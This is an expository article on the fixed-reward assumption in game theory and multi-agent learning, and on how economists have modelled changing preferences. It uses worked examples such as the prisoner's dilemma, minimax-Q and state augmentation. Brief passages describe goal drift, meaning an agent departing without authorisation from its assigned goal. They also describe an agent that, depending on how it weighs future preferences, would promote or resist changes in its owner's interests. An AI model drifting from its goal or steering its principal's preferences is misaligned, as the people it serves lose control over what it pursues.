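# Fixed rewards in multi-agent learning, and how agents can adapt when interests change

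## Games with fixed rewards, from 1944 to the first multi-agent learners

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In both fields, each player has a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and tries to make that number as large as possible on average. Researchers usually set these functions before play begins and don't change them while the players compute, learn and use their strategies, a convention called the fixed-reward assumption.

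The people, firms and machines that these models describe can change what they want. A commuter who wanted the fastest route may come to prefer a quiet one. A company that bought a pricing program to win customers may decide two years later that it would rather have profits. A program trained on the earlier goal keeps pursuing it, and the other players keep responding to behaviour that nobody wants any more. Economists have studied changing preferences since the 1950s, and computer scientists have worked on agents with changeable objectives since the 2000s, but most of the theory they inherited still assumes fixed rewards.

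### Utility and equilibrium

Tamer Başar, interviewed in *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, gives 1944 as the usual date for the start of game theory. That year, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theory of utility uses gambles to turn preferences into numbers. For example, a person might prefer outcome A to B and B to C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, and the person finds B exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 probability of A and a 0.3 probability of C, then B has utility 0.7.

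In its modern form, the theorem has four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles; the ranking contains no cycles; no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another; and mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses their order. Someone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by their expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each leaves the preferences the same. A change in the utilities is a change in preferences only if it alters the ranking of some outcomes or gambles.

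Utility in this sense records a ranking at one time. Osborne and Rubinstein's standard graduate textbook starts from each player's preferences and treats the payoff function as one way of writing them down. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) starts from the payoff function instead and explains the difference in a table of notation: "We assume a representation and fix it". This shortcut is harmless as long as the underlying preferences do not change.

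The simplest model that uses such numbers is the normal-form game. It has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ that gives player i a number for every combination of actions. Everyone chooses once, at the same time. A player may also randomise, in which case uᵢ stands for the expected payoff. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, required that "a definite set of payments" correspond to each combination of strategies, and the definition of equilibrium depends on that requirement. A combination of strategies s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

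uᵢ(s) = max over r of uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ),

where r runs over player i's possible strategies and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. No player gains by deviating alone, and the payoff function is the sole judge of what counts as a gain. The same strategies can therefore be an equilibrium on Monday and stop being one on Tuesday without anybody having acted differently.

The existence proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses payoffs in the same way. For every player and every action, Nash computes how much the player would gain by switching to that action, counting losses as zero. He adds each gain to the probability of that action and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The equilibria are exactly the strategies that this operation leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is at least one. Changing the payoffs changes the operation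 and usually moves its fixed points. The theorem guarantees that the new game also has an equilibrium, but does not show how to reach it from an equilibrium of the old game.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, even with constant payoffs, no rule for adjusting strategies that meets a minimal set of conditions leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Constant payoffs do keep the equilibria the same while the players look for them.

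### Markov games and the first learners

Most interactions last longer than one move. Shapley (1953) introduced stochastic games, which Solan and Vieille (2015) describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Machine-learning researchers usually call the model a Markov game and write it as a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, γ). N is the set of players, S is the set of possible states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to player i. When the players choose a joint action a in state s, play moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and player i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Each player looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected discounted sum of rewards. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single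 state is a repeated normal-form game.

Shapley studied two-player games in which one player's gain was the other's loss, and proved that every state has a definite value and that both players have optimal stationary policies. A stationary policy prescribes the same behaviour whenever a state recurs. The players lose nothing by using such policies here, because the state determines everything relevant to the decision, including the rewards.

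*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021), a set of lecture notes, works through the proof, which uses fixed rewards at one step. The proof starts with any guess about what each state is worth. In each state, the players then face a one-shot game whose entries are the immediate payoff plus the discounted guess for the next state. The value of that game becomes the new guess for the state. If this update is applied to two different guesses, the immediate payoffs are the same in both calculations because rewards are fixed, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is at most γ times the original, so repeating the update drives all guesses towards a single answer.

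If the payoffs shift by up to ε between two steps, they no longer cancel, and each step can add up to ε to the gap it is supposed to shrink. The same algebra shows that the correct values before and after a one-off change of ε differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is ten times the change in the payoffs when γ = 0.9. This bound applies only to the values, and an arbitrarily small change can still alter which action is best if two actions were nearly tied.

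Even when rewards are constant, the theory is weaker for games other than those between two opposed players. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that games with any mixture of common and conflicting interests have equilibria in stationary policies. But Garrido-Merchán explains that a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and that no repeated calculation like Shapley's finds them in general.

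Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought Shapley's model to programs that know neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities in advance and have to learn from experience. The reward function, in Littman's words, "specifies the agent's task". His algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a, o), one for each state s, own action a and opponent's action o. After each move it updates one entry:

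Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a, o) + η (r + γ V(s′)).

Here r is the reward just received, η is the learning rate, and V(s′) is the current table's estimate of the most the agent can secure from the next state against the worst possible opponent. The designer specifies the program's goal only through r.

Littman tried the algorithm on a miniature soccer game, played on a four-by-five grid, in which a goal was worth one point. He trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices. In each pair, one player learned against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. Littman then froze all four policies and trained a new challenger to beat each one. The minimax-Q players won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against these challengers, somewhat below the even score that an optimal policy guarantees,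 and the Q-learning players won none. The experiment tested the policies severely against new opponents, but the value of a goal never changed. The minimax guarantee also holds against any opponent, but only for one reward function.

Minimax-Q would also have been slow to adapt to a new reward. Littman reduced the learning rate from 1.0 to 0.01 over a million steps. At a rate of 0.01, each new observation moves an estimate one hundredth of the way to the new value, so closing half the gap takes about 69 visits to the same table entry. The decline is deliberate, because random noise would otherwise keep the estimates moving for ever. Szepesvári and Littman's later proof that the algorithm converges relies on learning rates that shrink towards zero. A learner that meets the proof's conditions therefore becomes steadily less responsive to later changes in its rewards.

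Once a policy is frozen, correcting the reward function has no effect on behaviour until training resumes. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls critics who asked why the agents should not simply keep learning. He concedes that separating training from testing was awkward, but still finds it reasonable to want "a high-quality non-learning artifact" at the end. That is reasonable for a soccer game whose rules never change, but harder to justify for a system that acts on behalf of someone who may change their mind.

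### Regret

A different way to judge a learner is to ask how much better it could have done. After T rounds of a repeated game, the external regret of player i is

Regᵢ(T) = max over a′ of Σₜ [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)],

where aᵗ is the joint action in round t, a₋ᵢᵗ is what the other players chose in that round, and a′ is one action that player i might have used throughout. It measures the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. Many simple learning rules keep this sum growing more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

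When every player learns in this way, their joint behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single action. The proof starts by dividing the regret by T, which turns the sum into an average over rounds. Because the same function uᵢ appears in every term, that average depends only on how often each joint action occurred. If no fixed action would have raised any player's average reward by more than a vanishing amount, the observed frequencies satisfy the definition in the limit.

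The argument fails if the payoffs change from round to round. It then matters when each joint action occurred as well as how often, and the overall frequencies need not be an equilibrium of any one game. The best single action is also a poor benchmark if the best action changes during play, so later work measures regret against benchmarks that change over time.

Having no external regret is a lenient standard even when payoffs are constant. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who always make the same move as each other and play each move a third of the time. They tie every round, and no single action would have done better on average, so neither has any external regret. Yet a player who knew the pattern and was about to choose rock could win by switching to paper.

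### Four changes that share a name

Researchers call an environment "non-stationary" when its behaviour changes over time, and in reinforcement learning the term can also cover changes in the reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "model" for the transition probabilities and the reward functions together. "Non-stationary" can therefore describe changes that call for quite different responses. For example, two delivery firms might run routing programs that share a city's roads.

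| What changes | In the delivery example | What happens to the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Other players' behaviour | The rival's program discovers a short cut, and the road fills up | It stays the same, though the same route now earns less |
| Circumstances | The city introduces a toll | The payoff of the toll road falls, while the firm wants profit as before |
| The interests of the person served | The owner comes to care about exhaust fumes near schools | Nothing, until somebody rewrites it |
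| The agent's own goal | After an update, the program pursues the number of stops instead of profit | It may stay the same while the program no longer pursues it |

Garrido-Merchán uses the term "the non-stationarity problem" for the difficulty that arises when other players learn. If everyone else in a Markov game follows a constant policy, a player faces an ordinary one-player problem, in which its reward is an average over what the others do. When the others learn, that average changes. Suppose cooperating gives a player a reward of 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. A player who always cooperates will see its reward fall from 3 to 0 as its partner learns to defect, even though the payoff table hasn't changed.

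Research on this problem still assumes fixed rewards, and the assumption yields useful results. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies games in which one common function tracks, up to an error α, what each player gains by deviating alone. In these games, players who see only their own costs can approach equilibrium even while all of them adapt at once. Apart from fixed error terms, their average distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/4 if they hold their policies constant while collecting samples, and as T to the power −2/15 if they update at every step, where T is the amount of experience. Halving the shrinking part therefore takes about 16 times as much experience in the first case and about 180 times as much in the second, and the results assume that rewards stay fixed throughout.

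A player that observes only its own earnings may be unable to tell a rival's new behaviour from a change in circumstances, since a crowded road and a toll both lower the return. A learner can still react to the loss because it shows up in the data. A change in the owner's interests, however, does not affect the data. The routing program receives the same reward for the road past the school as it did before the owner began to worry about fumes, so more data of the same kind will not help, and the information has to come from the owner.

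An agent's goal can change with or without its owner's approval. In goal revision, the agent replaces or amends its goal because the interests it serves have changed. Goal drift is an unauthorised departure from the assigned goal. Because both change what the agent pursues, an observer may be unable to tell them apart from behaviour alone and has to know what the owner wants now.

Rewards can vary without violating the fixed-reward assumption, which fails only when they change in a way the model did not provide for. An ice-cream seller may earn twice as much per cone in July as in January, but if the seasonal pattern is known beforehand, a single function of month and action describes the whole year. Including the month in the state is a simple case of state augmentation, which rewrites a changing reward as a fixed one. Mathematicians have long called games of this sort "nonstationary". In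 *Nonstationary Stochastic Games* (1984), the available actions and the laws of motion can depend on the stage of play, but a single payoff function, given at the outset, assigns an amount to each complete history.

### An example: players who come to care about each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a material payoff of 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. Let each player's utility be its own material payoff plus α times the other's, so that α measures how much it cares about the other player. When both players have the same α, their utilities are as follows, with player 1's first.

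| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3 + 3α, 3 + 3α | 5α, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 5α | 1 + α, 1 + α |

Defecting is better against a cooperator if 5 > 3 + 3α, which holds when α is below 2/3. It is better against a defector if 1 + α > 5α, which holds when α is below 1/4. Defection is therefore dominant (better whatever the other player does) when α is below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant when α is above 2/3.

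When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player's best response is the opposite of the other's action. In the equilibria without randomising, one player cooperates and the other defects, but separate learners have no obvious way to settle which of them cooperates. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the two actions are equally good when q(2 − 3α) = (1 − q)(4α − 1), which gives q = (4α − 1)/(1 + α). This probability rises from 0 at α = 1/4 to 1 at α = 2/3, and at α = 0.5 each player cooperates with probability 2/3.

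| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility when both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Utility of a lone cooperator | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Utility of a lone defector | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Utility when both defect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Equilibrium | Both defect | One of each, or both cooperate with probability 2/3 | Both cooperate |

Suppose that two programs learn their policies at α = 0, when their owners are indifferent to each other. Both learn to defect. The owners then become friends, and α rises to 0.8, but they keep using the same programs. Each owner gets a utility of 1.8, while mutual cooperation would give each 5.4. The old policies are no longer an equilibrium, since either owner would gain 2.2 per round if only their own program switched to cooperating. A program that uses the old payoffs will calculate zero regret, because under those payoffs cooperating against a defector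 earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Its regret under the new utilities grows by 2.2 every round.

The same table of utilities would arise if the owners remained indifferent to each other and a third party paid each of them 80% of whatever the other earned. The equilibria would be the same in both cases. The two cases differ greatly for the programs, however, because the payments would show up in their earnings and the friendship does not. With the payments, a learner could discover that cooperation had become worthwhile.

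If only player 1 changes, to α = 0.8, it does best to cooperate whatever player 2 does, while player 2, still at α = 0, does best to defect. In equilibrium, player 1 then receives a material payoff of 0 and player 2 receives 5, whereas both received 1 before. Player 2 gains without having to notice the change, because defecting was already its best action. Since player 2 always defects, player 1 would already cooperate at any α above 1/4.

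Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the measure. Player 1 has lost its entire material payoff, but under its new utility its payoff has risen from 1.8 to 4.0. If the new concern for player 2 is what the owner really wants, the program has served the owner well. But player 2 gains four points from the change, so it has a motive to bring it about by influencing the owner or tampering with the program. Repeated play, the usual remedy in a prisoner's dilemma, offers less protection than before. Player 1 can still threaten to answer defection with defection, but carrying out the threat would lower its payoff under the new utility by 2.2 in every round.

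## Changing preferences in economic theory, from 1955

Economists first studied changing preferences in a single person rather than in a game. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed sum over time. He concluded that if the person is free to reconsider the plan later, they will generally not follow it, even if nothing unexpected happens.

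### Planning against one's own later choices

Suppose a person gives full weight to whatever they receive today and half weight to everything later. They can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today the 10 is worth 5 to them and the 15 is worth 7.5, so they plan to wait for the 15. The next day, the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is still a day away and counts as 7.5, so they take the 10. The person has learned nothing new, and neither the rewards nor the rule for weighing them has changed.

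The reversal happens because the weights depend on distance from the present. Strotz contrasted this with weights that depend on the calendar. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason gets no stronger as the day approaches. He wrote the value that a person at time τ places on a path of consumption C as

Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the utility of consumption at time t and λ is the weight for a given distance from the present. As τ advances, λ slides along the calendar. Strotz proved that the person will stick to every plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, because only then do any two future dates keep the same relative weight. If each day of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, the two rewards are worth 8 and 9.6 today, and 10 and 12 tomorrow, so the person waits on both days. The discount factor γ in a Markov game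 has this form, which is why a player there has no reason to abandon its own best plan as time passes.

Someone who foresees the reversal can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. In the example, the person would give up as much as 2.5 today to secure the later reward. Strotz himself had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest he could have used. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the person will actually carry out.

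Strotz thought that people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are not sure, they also give something up to keep their options open. A commitment guards against a foreseeable lapse, but it also blocks a change of mind that the person would have good reason to act on.

Later theorists turned consistent planning into a game by treating the person on each day as a separate player. In an intrapersonal equilibrium, the person never wants to deviate from the plan, given what they will do on later days. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, trace the idea to the 1950s but date its rigorous treatment in continuous time to only about a decade before their review.

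Such a game can have several equilibria. Suppose the effort of doing a chore lowers the person's utility by 10 that day, and each day that ends with the chore undone lowers that day's utility by 4. The person gives all future losses half the weight of present ones.

| When the person does the chore | Cost as seen today |
|---|---|
| Today | 10 |
| Tomorrow | 4 + 10/2 = 9 |
| The day after tomorrow | 4 + 4/2 + 10/2 = 11 |

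The person would rather do the chore tomorrow than today, but would rather do it today than in two days. If they expect to do it on any even-numbered day, they wait on odd-numbered days and do it on even-numbered days, since waiting would then mean a delay of two days. The same reasoning works with odd and even exchanged. In another equilibrium, they do the chore with probability 2/3 each day. A deadline removes the ambiguity, because the person has to do the chore on the last day. They therefore wait on the day before, do it on the day before that, and so on back to the start.

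Krusell and Smith found the same contrast in a standard model of saving. The model has a definite solution when the horizon is finite, but a continuum of equilibria when it is infinite, even if consumption depends only on current wealth. Two identical people in the same situation may then make different decisions, so knowing exactly how a person's preferences will shift is not always enough to predict what they will do.

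*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that an equilibrium policy of this kind exists for a broad class of agents with shifting discount weights, but warns that it isn't always clear "philosophically" that the agent should play it. In the chore example, a person who expects to act only on even-numbered days does the chore on day zero at a cost of 10. They would rather do it on day one at a cost of 9, but they know that on day one they would put it off until day two. Each day's decision is the best response to the decisions on the other days, but no single day's preferences determine the whole plan.

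When several such people interact, each plays a game with their own future selves and another with the other people. *Variance strikes back* (2025) studies strategies that are an equilibrium between each player's present and future selves and also a Nash equilibrium between the players. It reviews earlier work on such games, including a contest in which two players with changing discount rates lobby over investment in a wind farm.

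All these models still take a great deal as fixed. Strotz's functions u and λ stay the same, and only the present date changes. Anyone who knows the two functions can calculate today what the person will want in ten years. As Strotz put it, the person abandons yesterday's plan, but not because their tastes have changed unexpectedly.

Strotz saw that even this limited change leaves no neutral way to judge what is best for a person, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Philosophers and computer scientists have since gone much further on the question of which of a person's successive preferences should count. People judge fairly well between dates that are all some way off, so Strotz suggested letting them bind themselves as long as the commitment did not begin for a couple of years.

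### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They proposed explaining changes in behaviour by prices and incomes, broadly understood, rather than by changes in taste.

Their method was to redefine what people want. In their theory, a household does not value market goods for themselves. It uses goods, time and skill to produce the things it does value, such as health or the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to more and more good music appears to develop a taste for it. Stigler and Becker instead wrote the person's utility as an unchanging function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation and Z stands for everything else. Appreciation depends on the time spent listening, t, and on a stock of skill, S:

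M = M(t, S), with Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

The second equation makes skill at age j depend on earlier appreciation and on education, E. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, experience has cut the time needed for a unit from an hour to twenty minutes. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less time, while U stays the same. Stigler and Becker called this accumulated skill "consumption capital".

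For heroin, they assumed the opposite effect, with past use lowering the stock, so that each unit of euphoria requires more of the drug. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to its cost, they take more heroin while enjoying less euphoria. A testable consequence is that a tax should reduce the use of harmful addictive goods less than the use of beneficial ones.

Stigler and Becker objected that economists could explain any puzzling behaviour by assuming a change in tastes, and they complained of the "endless degrees of freedom" this allowed. They applied the same objection to time preference, Strotz's subject, and knew of no significant behaviour that it had helped explain. In a footnote, they wrote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply a discount rate of zero.

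Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, answers that the assumption of stable tastes can also be made to fit any change in behaviour. An economist can add to the utility function some variable that changed at the same time or, if there is none, assume one that nobody can observe. Jacobs gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as a prime example of an assumed variable. He concludes that, strictly speaking, whether preferences are stable is a matter of definition. Choices alone cannot settle the question, because a test of stability has to assume that people choose rationally, and a test of rationality has to assume that their preferences are stable.

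The two descriptions differ in practice if the stock can be measured independently. An economist with records of how long people have listened to music can predict who will listen more next year, and may be wrong. If the only evidence for a stock of music skill is that the person now listens more, then "consumption capital" is just another name for taste.

Strohmaier and Messerli give another reply, from philosophy, in *Preference Change* (2023). They take preferences to be mental states that cause choices, whereas many economists use the word as shorthand for the choices themselves. On this view, there is a fact about whether a preference has changed, even if two models fit the choices equally well. Some changes result from new information. A person may decide they want to write a book after learning that nobody has written one on the subject, because they wanted to fill such a gap all along.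 Strohmaier and Messerli argue that other changes are fundamental and can't be explained by any discovery about the world. An agent acting for someone needs to distinguish the two kinds of change. It can respond to new information by recalculating how to reach the same goal, but after a fundamental change that goal would be the wrong one.

### Putting the preference into the state

Stigler and Becker's stock of skill is an example of state augmentation. The general construction starts with a reward r(s, a; θ), which depends on the state s, the action a and a reward parameter θ that records what the person currently wants. If θ changes during play, the reward for the same s and a changes too. The modeller now defines a larger state (s, θ) and a new reward function

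r̃((s, θ), a) = r(s, a; θ).

This function never changes, because θ has become one of its inputs. The modeller also needs a law of motion for θ. If μ(θ′ | θ, s, a) is the probability that the next value is θ′, and the two parts of the state move independently given the present, then

P̃((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a) = P(s′ | s, a) μ(θ′ | θ, s, a).

In a game, θ lists the parameters of all the players, and each player has its own r̃ᵢ. If there are finitely many states, actions and values of θ, and everyone can observe θ, the game is an ordinary Markov game. Fink and Takahashi's theorem of 1964 then guarantees an equilibrium in stationary policies. These policies can respond to changes in preferences because they specify an action for each value of θ.

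In the prisoner's dilemma between two owners, the parameter is α, the weight that each gives to the other's payoff. Suppose α starts at 0, and after each round there is a 10% chance that the owners become friends, which raises α to 0.8 permanently. In one equilibrium of the larger game, both programs defect while α = 0 and cooperate once α = 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, this equilibrium is worth 30.8 to each owner from the start, compared with 13.8 if the programs cannot see α and always defect. The entire gain comes from specifying the possible friendship and its probability in advance and showing the programs when it occurs.

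The construction becomes less useful as these conditions fail. A program that does not observe θ has to form a belief about it, and if the programmers initially gave some value zero probability, no evidence will raise that probability under Bayes' rule. The delivery firm faces a similar problem when its owner comes to care about exhaust fumes near schools. If the programmers allowed only for changes in the weights on speed and profit, no value of θ represents a concern about fumes. The state may not even record where the schools are, and then no function of it could express the owner's new interest.

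Besides a list of every possible value of θ, a program needs the law of motion, which describes how θ changes over time. This is hard to learn from experience. A program can learn how traffic behaves from thousands of journeys, but an owner may change their mind about something important only once in ten years. The players also need to anticipate each other's changes, so the number of states grows quickly with the number of players. With ten possible values of θ for each of four players, the enlarged game has 10,000 times as many states as the original.

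State augmentation also rests on the judgement that each future round should be valued by the preferences that will hold at that time. In the earlier case, only player 1 comes to care about player 2, who always defects. Player 1's utility is 1 per round before the change and 4 after it, each measured by the preferences it has at the time, so an agent that maximises the augmented reward would help bring the change about. By player 1's present preferences, the change lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so an agent that used those preferences for all future rounds would try to prevent it.

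Even the comparison between 4 and 1 has no firm basis. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so dividing every utility at α = 0.8 by five doesn't change player 1's preferences at that value. The 4 then becomes 0.8, which is less than 1, and the agent that maximises the augmented reward resists the change as well. Player 1's choices at either value of α don't determine how to compare the two scales. Strotz met the same difficulty when he likened a person's successive selves to different people whose utilities have no common measure.

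Strotz's own problem does not fit into an augmented state this simply, because the weight of a reward depends both on when it arrives and on when the person evaluates it. Adding today's date to the state doesn't produce a single total that the person would want to maximise every day, so economists added players to the model instead of states.

### Preferences that spread through their results

State augmentation requires a law of motion for preferences, and evolutionary game theorists have proposed one. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the idea in 1992, and economists now call it the indirect evolutionary approach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise it as a loop in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and these payoffs determine which preferences become more common. People in the model pursue material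 payoffs only if they have selfish preferences. A preference is stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a small group with other preferences cannot do better and spread.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied which outcomes are stable when people are randomly paired to play a game. They found that if people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating, is stable.

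In a prisoner's dilemma, let the material payoffs be 3 points each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that everyone is selfish at first, so all defect and earn 1. A few "scrupulous" people then arrive, who dislike exploiting a cooperator so much that they value the 5 points at only 2. They prefer to cooperate with a cooperator (3 against 2) and to defect against a defector (1 against 0).

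If preferences are visible, a scrupulous person who meets a selfish one expects defection and defects too, so both earn 1. Two scrupulous people who meet can both cooperate and earn 3 each. If scrupulous newcomers make up 1% of the population, they earn an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, while the selfish majority earns 1. The newcomers do slightly better and spread, so universal defection is not stable. For a similar reason, no inefficient outcome is stable, since newcomers can treat the majority as the majority treats itself and do better among themselves.

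If preferences are hidden, the scrupulous newcomers can't recognise each other. Each almost certainly faces a defector and therefore defects, so they earn the same as everyone else. If a few selfish people instead enter a population of scrupulous cooperators, the cooperators defect against them when preferences are visible, which holds them to a payoff of 1. If preferences are hidden, the selfish newcomers earn 5 from almost everyone they meet.

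| Average material payoffs | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1% scrupulous newcomers in a selfish population | Newcomers 1.02, majority 1.00 | Newcomers 1.00, majority 1.00 |
| 1% selfish newcomers in a scrupulous, cooperating population | Newcomers 1.00, majority 2.98 | Newcomers 4.96, majority 2.97 |

The second row shows why the result holds when preferences are hidden. If some action would earn more than the one people currently take, a newcomer who always wants to take that action will profit, because the others cannot identify the newcomer and treat them differently. Such an action exists unless people are already playing a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

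Dekel and colleagues also considered players who see their opponent's preferences only some of the time. Most of their conclusions still hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible, but even a small chance of recognition may make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable. Suppose each player independently sees the other's type with probability 0.1. Newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes might cooperate when they recognise another newcomer and defect otherwise. When two newcomers meet, both cooperate with probability 0.01, only one cooperates with probability 0.18, and both defect with probability 0.81. They earn an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.29 each. Against the selfish majority they always defect and earn 1, so overall they do better than the majority and spread.

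This depends on recognition being reliable when it happens. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often the signal arrives. A newcomer that relies on such a signal mistakes members of the majority for its own kind nearly as often as it recognises a real partner. Because defectors are far more numerous, it mostly ends up cooperating with them and loses more than it gains.

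### Choosing partners and learning rules

These models match people at random, but people often choose their partners. Wang and Wu model a large population whose members pair off by choice. They call an outcome stable if every pair has an agreement that neither partner wants to break, and no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Partners may use a shared random signal to decide who takes which role.

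Neither selfish people nor people who maximise the pair's total payoff do well in every such game. Selfish pairs can be stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. People who care only about the total will accept any division of it, so a partner can take nearly everything. A compromise between the two does not solve the problem. Wang and Wu report that for every weighted average of selfishness and concern for the total, there is a game in which that preference is at a disadvantage. This covers the preferences in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, because

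own payoff + α × other's payoff = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × total payoff.

So no single α between 0 and 1 is safe in all games.

Two kinds of preference succeed when types are visible. People with either kind rank their aims instead of averaging them. "Morally constrained selfish" people want first for the pair to play efficiently and then, among efficient outcomes, to get as much as possible for themselves. If their share is too small, they can leave and agree on an equal split with somebody of their own type. "Parochial efficient" people value only matches with their own type, and in those matches they maximise the pair's total payoff.

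When types are hidden, only the parochial preference keeps its advantage. A morally constrained selfish person who leaves a bad match risks getting a new partner of another type who behaves differently. Parochial people get no utility from other types, so they risk nothing by leaving. They end up matched with one another and play efficiently. Partner choice thus overturns the earlier result that hidden preferences favour selfish play, though Wang and Wu assume that people can form new pairs without cost or delay.

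The same method can be applied to what a learning program maximises. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of learners that repeatedly try small changes to their strategies. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. Another kind of learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff and to reduce the difference between the two payoffs, with more weight on the second aim when the difference is large.

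In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one of them used the other rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, the learner using that rule cooperates occasionally because doing so raises the players' combined payoff. It then learns to cooperate on conditions that make cooperation the selfish opponent's best response. The result did not extend to every game. In the stag hunt, where mutual defection is also an equilibrium, even two learners using this rule could settle on that worse outcome.

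McAvoy and colleagues then let the players switch learning rules according to their long-run payoffs. Selfish learning did well when rules changed about as fast as strategies, but other kinds of learning repeatedly displaced it when rules changed more slowly. A learner with social aims earns lower payoffs while drawing its opponent into cooperation, and it needs time to make up the loss.

Preferences change in these models, but the material payoffs, which measure players' success and determine which preferences spread, are fixed. In some later models, players' behaviour can also change a shared environment, which in turn changes the material payoffs. In the models of Dekel and colleagues and of Wang and Wu, each individual's preferences stay the same. The population changes because people with some preferences become more numerous than people with others.

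Material success is also a poor guide to whether a new preference is good for the person who has it. An evolutionary process would remove a person's concern for a friend who always defects, even if the person fully endorsed that concern. A program that revised its goals by copying whichever goals earned the most would wrongly remove it too.

### Preferences that adjust as prices do

In *Biased preferences equilibrium*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (2021) dropped selection and had preferences adjust instead of prices. In a market, when more people want a good than can have it, the price rises until enough of them choose differently. In the model, each person's options stay the same, and a common shift in values makes the choices compatible. Rubinstein and Wolinsky compare this to Aesop's fox, who stops wanting the grapes it cannot reach.

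In the model, each person's utility is a weighted sum of parts, λ₁v₁(y₁) + λ₂v₂(y₂) + …, with the same weights for everyone. An equilibrium consists of a set of weights and one choice per person. Each choice must be the person's best under the weighted preferences, and all the choices must be possible together. If each person's preferences could instead change in any way, every feasible outcome would be an equilibrium.

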